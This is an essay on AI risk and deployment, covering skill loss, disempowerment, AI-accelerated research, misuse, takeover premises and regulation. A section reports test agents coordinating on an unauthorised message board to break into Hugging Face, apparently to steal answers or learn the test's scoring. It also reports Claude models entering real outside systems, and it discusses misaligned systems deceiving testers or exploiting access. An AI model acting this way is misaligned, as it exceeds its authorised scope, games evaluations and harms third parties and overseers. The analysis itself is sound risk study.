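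After only minutes of using AI, people can do worse without it than people who never had it. In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people answered reading questions with or without AI, then the researchers took the AI away. Former AI users solved 76% of the remaining questions, compared with 89% for the others. The AI users also skipped more questions, so some of the difference may come from lost patience. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI's help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people chose whether to ask, and weaker players may have asked more often.

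### Handing over judgement

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They count someone as disempowered only if AI distorts that person's picture of reality or leads them to judge or act against their own values.

The researchers, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used an automated tool to look for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The most common severe risk, that the user would end up with badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day could still include tens of thousands of such cases. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and how many hours to wait before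 replying. A few later regretted sending the messages because they hadn't sounded like their own.

The share of user-rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may reflect a change in who was giving ratings. Users also rated the risky conversations more highly than average. If that holds generally, a company that trains its AI to please users could unintentionally encourage them to give up their own judgement.

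*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how this might happen to one person. It measures disempowerment as what someone could have achieved without an AI adviser minus what they can expect to achieve with one, judged by their original goals. Good advice can make the result negative, which means the person gains. But under the model's assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by ignoring it. Someone could therefore benefit from AI's advice while becoming less able to do without it. The model assumes the person's goals stay the same, so it leaves out the further possibility that the advice changes them.

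### What it costs to withdraw AI

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were coming to rely on Chinese AI models. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies can download these models, run them on their own computers and adapt them cheaply. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports the chairs' view that removing the models later would take years.

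The chairmen want to restrict the models, so they have a reason to stress how fast companies are becoming dependent on them. A programmer can sometimes switch a product to another model in an afternoon, but a company that has trained a model on its own data would have to train the replacement too, test everything that relies on it and find every supplier that uses the old one. An earlier case suggests that an estimate of years can be realistic. In 2020 Congress set up a programme to remove Chinese equipment from the networks of small American telephone companies. The cost came to about $5 billion, and the work was unfinished more than four years later. Replacing equipment on thousands of masts is slower than replacing software, but the telephone companies knew where their equipment was, while a company may not know which of its suppliers use a given model.

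Even this would only replace one company's AI with another's. Going back to work without AI would take longer if the people who used to do it had left or forgotten how. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than a decade. When their firm lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Sometimes an AI supplier fails before its customers decide whether to keep using its product. Character.AI, which offers AI companions, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Its users' private conversations were among the assets it could sell. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to their sale, as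 TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to a court's approval. The company's own statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), promises that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults may therefore notice little change, but they had no say in who would own their conversations. A firm that loses an AI supplier can look for another that does the same job, but someone attached to a particular companion may not accept a substitute and has no contract that gives them time to prepare.

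These cases show that withdrawal can be expensive and that users may not control when it happens, but not that withdrawal has become impossible anywhere. The chairmen could still propose restrictions, and a court still has to approve the sale.

### Votes, owners and firms

People who no longer work can still vote. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they turn out at elections. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state can get a great deal of money from sources other than its citizens' work and still answer to them. Both examples are strong evidence against the claim that governments serve people only because they need their labour.

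Kulveit and colleagues can reply that votes have force only if someone carries out the result. Norway's soldiers, judges and tax officials are still people, and its workers have a reason to protect pensioners because they expect to retire one day. The oil states suggest that strong institutions can survive when a state stops depending on its citizens in one way, but no state has yet stopped depending on them in every way at once.

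Human ownership of AI companies offers another protection, because the profits go to people, who remain the economy's customers even if wages disappear. That would keep the economy serving its owners, but most households own little. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, regards concentrated ownership as the main danger, because a small elite that owned most of the AI and no longer needed anyone else's work would have little reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but extreme. Some people would still control AI, but that would do little to help everyone else.

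Firms also have good reasons to keep control. An AI agent that buys the wrong parts costs its owner money, and a bank whose lending software breaks the rules has to answer to its regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many future jobs to consist of controlling AI for this reason. This is a strong argument against the fear that companies will carelessly release AI that nobody can direct, but a weaker one against the fear of gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every firm directed its AI perfectly towards its own profit.

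Firms might also stop paying people to supervise AI if the supervision made results worse. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One trial with written cases is a poor reason to remove doctors from a hospital, but it shows how keeping a person involved could look like a waste of money.

### Does AI have to be better at nearly everything?

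Past automation removed a great many jobs without removing people's influence. Around 1900, about 40% of American workers were in farming, and now fewer than 2% are, yet workers as a whole still receive a similar share of national income. They moved to work that machines couldn't do. Carvalho replies that they mostly moved from manual tasks to ones that needed more thought, and that after AI there may be no further tasks of that kind for them to move to.

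Perhaps the most important dispute is over how much AI would have to do before people lost their economic influence. Suppose a legal case takes ten tasks of one hour each, and AI learns to do nine of them for almost nothing. A lawyer can now handle ten cases in the time one used to take, but each case still needs an hour of human work. If there are enough clients, the lawyer's hour may become more valuable. Once AI can do the tenth task equally well, that hour is worth only what it costs to have AI do the task.

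On this reasoning, people could keep most of their economic influence until AI could do nearly everything, and then lose it quickly. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified graph in which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before full automation. So the objection that their argument needs AI to match people at almost every task is largely right about the economy. Today's AI still can't finish most office work alone, and robots are further behind, so the economic part of the danger is probably not close.

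But that also means wages would be a poor warning sign. They might rise for years, and people would take this as evidence that the worry was mistaken. This is Collingridge's dilemma again: by the time the evidence appears, the problem has become hard to fix.

A government could become much harder to remove from power well before AI could do every job. To stop depending on its citizens, it would have to replace its soldiers, police and tax officials, but not its plumbers or nurses, though it would still need an economy to tax.

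### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh give too little weight to resistance. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse, as when richer AI companies lobby for rules that make them richer still, but they neglect feedback in the other direction, such as protests, new political movements or a widespread dislike of being managed by machines. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds, so some could learn from others' mistakes. Jedlička considers a smooth slide into powerlessness, with hardly any opposition, historically implausible.

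Some resistance of this kind already exists, including bans on AI legal advice and opposition to driverless cars. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken such resistance, because a firm or country that holds back falls behind those that don't. They also fear that governments could use AI to predict protests and prevent them.

Jedlička doesn't conclude that the future will be safe. People may react to what they expect AI to do, even if it never does it, just as a false rumour can set off a bank run. Jedlička calls an upheaval caused by such reactions a "social singularity" and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from it as well as from advanced AI itself. The criticism is therefore much stronger against the word "gradual" than against the idea that society could lose control of its direction. Resistance would have the best chance while firms and governments still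 need the people who take part, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.

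## Which dangers do not wait for wide use?

Even if AI stayed confined to a few laboratories and firms, a developer could still use it to build far more capable AI, a criminal could still misuse it, and an AI system could still do harm while its developer was testing it. Many other dangers would stay small. People don't forget how to do work they still do themselves, and a fault in an AI system can't disrupt a thousand hospitals if they don't use it.

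### Takeoff without diffusion

Sarma and colleagues describe takeoff and diffusion as "related but distinct". If takeoff is fast and diffusion is slow, AI could improve enormously inside a laboratory while the economy barely changes. Outsiders would know little about the new capabilities until the company decided to release them. Conversely, modest improvements could spread quickly and change the economy.

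Two definitions of takeoff add to the confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano measures economic output, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that would be startling growth, about 19% a year, but everyone would see it happening. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense could be over before any economic statistic changed.

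Researchers disagree about how far takeoff would outpace diffusion. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think companies will release each improvement, and people will see its effects, before the next big one arrives. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff gives them some support, because under many of its assumptions AI has already transformed much of the world by the time it fully matches people. Others expect shortages of computing power or good ideas to hold AI back, perhaps for more than a decade after it can do all AI research.

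Outsiders may not be able to tell from public releases how fast AI is improving as it happens. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from *Hyperdimensional*, compares them to someone standing by a road as one car passes at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is huge to the drivers, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars.

### How much AI research does AI do?

AI now does a large share of the routine work of building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks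 that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

People still choose the direction of the work. At OpenAI, planning accounts for a tiny fraction of what the agents write, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best Claude model suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic deliberately picked these moments, which favours Claude in the comparison, but the improvement is still informative.

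When AI makes staff faster, research speeds up by less. Suppose an experiment takes ten weeks, six spent on human work and four waiting for computers. If AI makes the human work four times faster, the experiment takes five and a half weeks, about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if the human work took no time, the experiment would take four weeks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff who did everything four times faster would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. In a March poll, Anthropic's researchers put their own gain at around four times, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

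The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at twice their earlier pace. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be the ones AI is improving at fastest. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

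Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment.

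Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For example, if one year's worth of progress takes six months, the next takes three, the next six weeks and so on, the total never exceeds a year. But if progress stays at twice the old rate, ten years' worth takes five years. METR's evidence supports a single doubling far better than repeated ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the short extrapolation very seriously, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. Salvaggio is more sceptical, noting that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public.

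None of this requires hospitals or banks to use AI, but it does require AI companies to use it very deeply in their own work. These companies may already be losing some of the human help they could fall back on. Fewer people now go to several OpenAI teams that used to help researchers fix their experiments, and one of those teams has stopped holding help sessions.

### Misuse by a single attacker

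Kapoor and Narayanan exempt misuse from their argument about slow adoption. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal with a capable model and a target can act without the testing, staff training and agreement on liability that a hospital needs.

Unreliability limits how much authority hospitals give AI, but it hinders criminals much less. A hospital would reject a tool that worked 1% of the time, while a fraudster who tried it on 10,000 people would have 100 victims.

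Keeping the best models inside a few firms would help for a while, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the frontier. They also point out that an attack in the physical world takes more than information. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and the practical skill to use them, and governments can make each of these harder to get whether or not AI is involved.

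In computer security, AI can help defenders as much as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it large amounts of unexpected data. Fuzzers have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But attackers had the advantage in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

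Slow adoption may be a disadvantage in software security, even though it protects jobs. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software, one model found more than 10,000 serious ones, so many that the main delay is now in repairing them. Organisations that run the software must then install each repair, which may take a small hospital months. Attackers don't have to wait for this process, so organisations that are slow to install repairs stay exposed for longer.

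Faster AI research could make this worse. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that faster research could lead to capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological misuse sooner, and leave too little time to measure them and test safeguards.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to OpenAI's early account, reported by The Decoder. METR concluded that they mainly seemed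 to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

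The tests asked the models to hack, so these cases are weak evidence about how the same models would behave when drafting letters. They are also not evidence of a plan to seize power, since the agents seem to have taken their test tasks too far. But they do show that a model kept in a laboratory can still cause harm outside it. OpenAI's agents could harm Hugging Face because it was on the internet, whether or not it used them.

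### Carlsmith's six premises

Whether misaligned AI could cause a far larger disaster depends partly on why anyone would deploy it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a case for such a disaster by 2070 in six premises and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column below is a judgement about whether each premise depends on AI being in wide use.

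| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Needs wide use? |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | No |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | No, though a large market strengthens them |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | No |
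| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | Partly |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Partly |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | No |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The numbers are guesses, as Carlsmith stresses, but multiplying them shows how much a doubt about one affects the total. For example, someone who thought that confining AI would halve the fifth probability should halve the total, but not dismiss it.

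Under the second and third premises, a careful company might still deploy a dangerous system because the system passes its tests, is worth a great deal of money, and might do harm that would fall largely on other people. Carlsmith lists competition, the number of developers and deception by the AI among the factors that make such a decision more likely. A company can also deploy a system without selling it to the public. If an AI company let a misaligned system run its research, the system would have access to valuable computers and would help design its successors.

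### How wide use changes these dangers

Wide use can speed up AI development because the revenue pays for more computing power, which helps make better models. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That rate may not last. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months. Investors or governments could also fund development if AI had few customers, but probably not on the same scale for as long.

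Wide use would also give a misaligned system more ways to act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to break in, but an agent that already handles a company's email and payments would have much less to break into.

On the other hand, wide use reveals rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in a million tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but users who give the model ten million tasks a day will see it about ten times a day. This is a good argument for releasing models gradually, while they are still too weak to do catastrophic harm. Gradual release also lets the public and governments learn what AI can do, and lets defenders start using it.

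Relying on users to notice problems works best for faults that show up in ordinary use. It works badly for the kind of system Carlsmith worries about most, which behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Warnings can also come from other sources, as when tests and disclosures revealed the break-ins of 2026.

The case against gradual release is that each release earns money for the next model and shows competitors what is possible. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. In their statement, which Clark reprinted in full, the employees describe intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

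Gradual release also gives less warning as research speeds up. If a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, and research doubles in speed, the public will be behind by what used to be a year's progress rather than six months'. Releasing models sooner would narrow the gap but leave less time for testing, so outsiders may learn more from inspecting the models companies use internally.

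A warning also has to change what companies do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its security. In August it further restricted Astra, its most advanced model class, and the computing power going to Astra for this kind of work fell by 59.2% in a week. But other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the warning slowed work on the riskiest model but hardly reduced total computing use.

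Gradual release therefore seems most useful against ordinary faults and least useful against a fast takeoff, when the most important model is one the public hasn't seen.

### What depends on the embedding assumption

Misuse, harm during testing and a fast takeoff could all happen before AI is widely used. Misuse requires only one attacker with a good enough model, and harm during testing requires only a laboratory with imperfect security. A fast takeoff requires AI to be deeply embedded only in the companies that build it. Common-mode failures across hospitals or banks, the loss of non-AI fallbacks and gradual disempowerment all require AI to be widely or deeply embedded in society, so there is good reason to worry less about them for now if its use spreads slowly or stays shallow.

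The danger of a takeover by misaligned AI depends partly on how widely AI is used. A takeover could begin in a single company, and a sufficiently capable system might need nothing more. A weaker system would depend much more on the accounts, machines and authority people had already given to AI, so limiting those would make it less likely to succeed. The Census Bureau found that only about a quarter of American firms use AI. That is somewhat reassuring about a takeover by a weaker system, but it is almost no help in predicting how fast Anthropic's next model will improve.

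## Should AI be slowed or kept out of critical sectors?

A proposal to restrict AI could be as broad as a court order stopping OpenAI from training its next model, or as narrow as a hospital trying each update on one ward first. Most proposals involve one of six measures, which deal with different dangers.

| Measure | Example | Danger it mainly reduces | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
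| Halting development | A court order against training new frontier models | A fast takeoff, and misuse of models more capable than today's | Faults in AI that people already use |
| Delaying release | Testers and defenders get a model months before the public | Misuse while defenders are unprepared | Harm inside the laboratory |
| Barring a use | No AI therapists | Accidents and dependence in that use | Unofficial use, and misuse by criminals |
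| Requiring human approval | A doctor signs every prescription | Isolated mistakes | Mistakes that look plausible to the doctor |
| Excluding a supplier | No Chinese models in power grids | Spying, sabotage or a sudden cut-off by that supplier | Faults in everyone else's models |
| Staging the rollout | A tenth of hospitals get each update first | Common-mode failures | Faults that take years to show |

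The wrong measure can require large sacrifices without reducing the danger. For example, a halt to frontier training would not have fixed Epic's old sepsis tool, which used a simple statistical technique, and keeping AI out of hospitals would do almost nothing about a takeoff inside an AI company.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has the broadest law, the AI Act. It bans some uses of AI and allows other "high-risk" ones under strict conditions, including human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists nine banned practices. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses include AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport, and in robot-assisted surgery.

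Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was that nobody had finished the technical standards that companies could use to show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments don't fix this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*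 (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

An exemption could extend the effects of the postponement well beyond 16 months. According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Only systems used by public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A private power company that installs an AI control system in November 2027 could therefore run it for many years without meeting the new requirements, although other safety laws would still apply. This gives suppliers a reason to sell systems before the rules start and then put off redesigning them, which a regulator worried about dependence would not want.

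Medical devices already need approval in Europe and the United States. FDA guidance from December 2024 explains how makers can get planned updates approved in advance. That lets them repair faults sooner, but the agency doesn't review each of those updates separately.

Some American states have banned AI therapy. Illinois has prohibited companies from offering it since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists can still use AI for paperwork. A similar law took effect in Nevada in July 2025. These laws don't stop people, such as lonely teenagers, from confiding in ordinary chatbots.

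The United States and China have made only a vague promise about AI in military decisions. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described their agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. Under the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while under the second, no major operation should begin without human involvement. The second is much weaker, because a general could approve a campaign and then let AI choose every target.

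*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. A less noticed September agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, reported in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), may prove more useful.

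The United States has also begun to exclude Chinese suppliers. In October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's technology in civilian federal agencies' computer systems. The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) welcomes the order. A bill from the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, would extend the ban to all AI models from countries the US considers adversaries, but Congress hasn't passed it. China's commerce ministry described the order as covering Chinese companies' AI in general and accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

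On 20 November, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), proposed going further. Their report makes 12 recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). None of this is law, and both Republicans will lose their chairs when Democrats take control of the House in January.

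The chairmen's proposal wouldn't stop hackers from using Chinese models, because a bank that bans DeepSeek from its own computers can still be attacked with it. They describe how an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Their most widely useful recommendation is probably an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Companies can download, adapt and rename a model, so a customer may not know what it has bought. A list would make any faulty model easier to find and remove, wherever it came from.

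Four non-profit groups sued in San Francisco on 12 November, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), emphasises bioweapons and cyberattacks, dangers that don't depend on hospitals or banks using AI.

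State governments have made narrower requests. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that month that it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued the company in October to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the AI is aligned with human values.

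### Does human approval work?

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how well radiologists do this. The study gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, which they were told came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 test images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
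|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They also misrated nearly a fifth of the images that came with a correct suggestion. Overall, they did about as well as someone who accepted every suggestion, and the less experienced radiologists did worse. The supposed AI was wrong 30% of the time, far more than a clinic would tolerate, but radiologists might be even less watchful with a system that was nearly always right.

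Other studies have found a smaller effect. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed research on software that advises people, much of it in medicine. In results pooled from several studies, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This suggests that people catch some of the software's mistakes but also make mistakes they would have avoided without it.

At work, people may have too little time to check anything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A human was involved in that decision,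 so it would have satisfied either version of the promise Bessent described.

Some changes can make approval more effective. A doctor can record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Airports add fake images of weapons to baggage scans to keep staff alert and measure how many they miss, and a hospital could do the same with wrong prescriptions. The hospital could also ask doctors to check fewer cases and give them more time for each. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor, in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, oppose laws that distinguish only between fully automated decisions and all others. They want regulators to recognise forms of oversight that don't require a person to approve every decision.

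Human approval is useful where mistakes are obvious and the reviewer has time to catch them. It protects poorly against common-mode failures, where many systems make the same mistake, because every reviewer may miss that mistake if it looks plausible.

### How long would it take to withdraw a faulty system?

The best case for restricting AI is that when a system is widely used, one fault can reach everyone who shares it, and people who depend on it can't withdraw it quickly. Neither problem is a reason to reject a useful tool outright, since the tool might save more lives than its faults take.

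Suppose a tool for choosing drug doses saves 100 lives a year across a country's hospitals. Each year there is a 2% chance that it develops a hidden fault, which then costs 3,000 lives for every year the tool stays in use. These numbers are illustrative. The expected loss for each year of use is:

chance of a fault × lives lost per year × years until withdrawal

If hospitals can withdraw the tool within a year of the fault appearing, the expected loss is 0.02 × 3,000 × 1 = 60 lives. The tool saves 100, so it is worth using. If withdrawal takes three years, the expected loss is 180 lives, and the country would be better off without the tool. The expected loss equals the number of lives saved when withdrawal takes 20 months. The tool is equally accurate in each case, and only the time hospitals need to stop using it differs.

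Suppose that, of the three years until withdrawal, doctors need one to notice the fault and hospitals need two to hire and train enough pharmacists to replace the tool. A hospital that had kept its pharmacists could withdraw the tool after one year. Keeping them costs money that could have saved, say, 20 lives a year elsewhere.

Staging reduces the loss in a different way. Suppose faults arrive in updates, and a tenth of hospitals try each update for six months before the rest get it. A faulty update causes 150 deaths during the trial. If the hospitals find the fault during the trial, they go back to the previous version at once. If they don't, the fault spreads to every hospital and causes 9,000 more deaths over three years. The figures in the table apply if half of all faults are found during trials.

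| Arrangement | Lives saved a year | Expected lives lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal takes one year | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Withdrawal takes three years | 100 | 180 | −80 |
| Three years, with staged updates | 100 | 93 | +7 |
| One year, because hospitals pay for a fallback | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| Staged updates and a paid-for fallback | 80 | 33 | +47 |

Staged updates alone make the tool barely worth having. Adding a fallback gives a better result than using a tool that has neither precaution but that hospitals can withdraw in a year. A regulator could therefore do better by attaching conditions to the tool than by simply allowing or banning it.

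The same method shows when waiting for more testing makes sense. Suppose another year of tests would halve the chance of a fault to 1%. With a one-year withdrawal, waiting loses a net 40 lives during the tests and then saves 30 more a year, so it makes up the loss 16 months after the launch. With a three-year withdrawal, the tests turn an expected loss of 80 lives a year into an expected gain of 10.

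A hospital's experience with the tool would be a bad guide to its risks. The tool has about an 82% chance of running for ten years without a fault, in which case it would have saved 1,000 people and anyone who had warned against it would seem to have been wrong. But if withdrawing it takes three years, a single fault would kill 9,000 people.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies based on probabilities like the 2% here. They argue that forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model from which to estimate AI's catastrophic risks, and that their guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. That is a serious problem for the example, because the tool is worth using even with three-year withdrawal if the true chance of a fault is below 1.1%, and not worth using even with one-year withdrawal if it is above 3.3%. Between those figures, whether the tool is worth using depends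 on the time until withdrawal. A hospital can't measure the chance of a hidden fault, but it can measure much of that time by switching the tool off for a day and seeing what happens.

### What restriction costs

If the tool in the example never developed a fault, banning it would lead to 100 more deaths a year, and nobody would know which patients it would have saved. Patients harmed by AI can sue, but those who die because a hospital didn't have it will probably never learn that it could have helped, so regulators face more pressure over the harm they allow than over the benefits they delay. The Swedish mammography trial and Waymo's safety record suggest that those benefits can be real even where mistakes are serious.

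People also share faults that take a long time to correct. For decades, experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert et al., 2005) concluded that a proper review of the evidence from 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK alone. A fair comparison would weigh AI's hidden faults against those in what people do now, which may be just as hard to estimate.

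A ban may also lead people to use AI without oversight. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator intervened. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. If a hospital bans chatbots, some doctors will use them on their own phones, where the hospital can't check the answers or warn them about a fault. Bans are much easier to enforce for AI that an organisation has to buy and install, such as software for a power station's control room.

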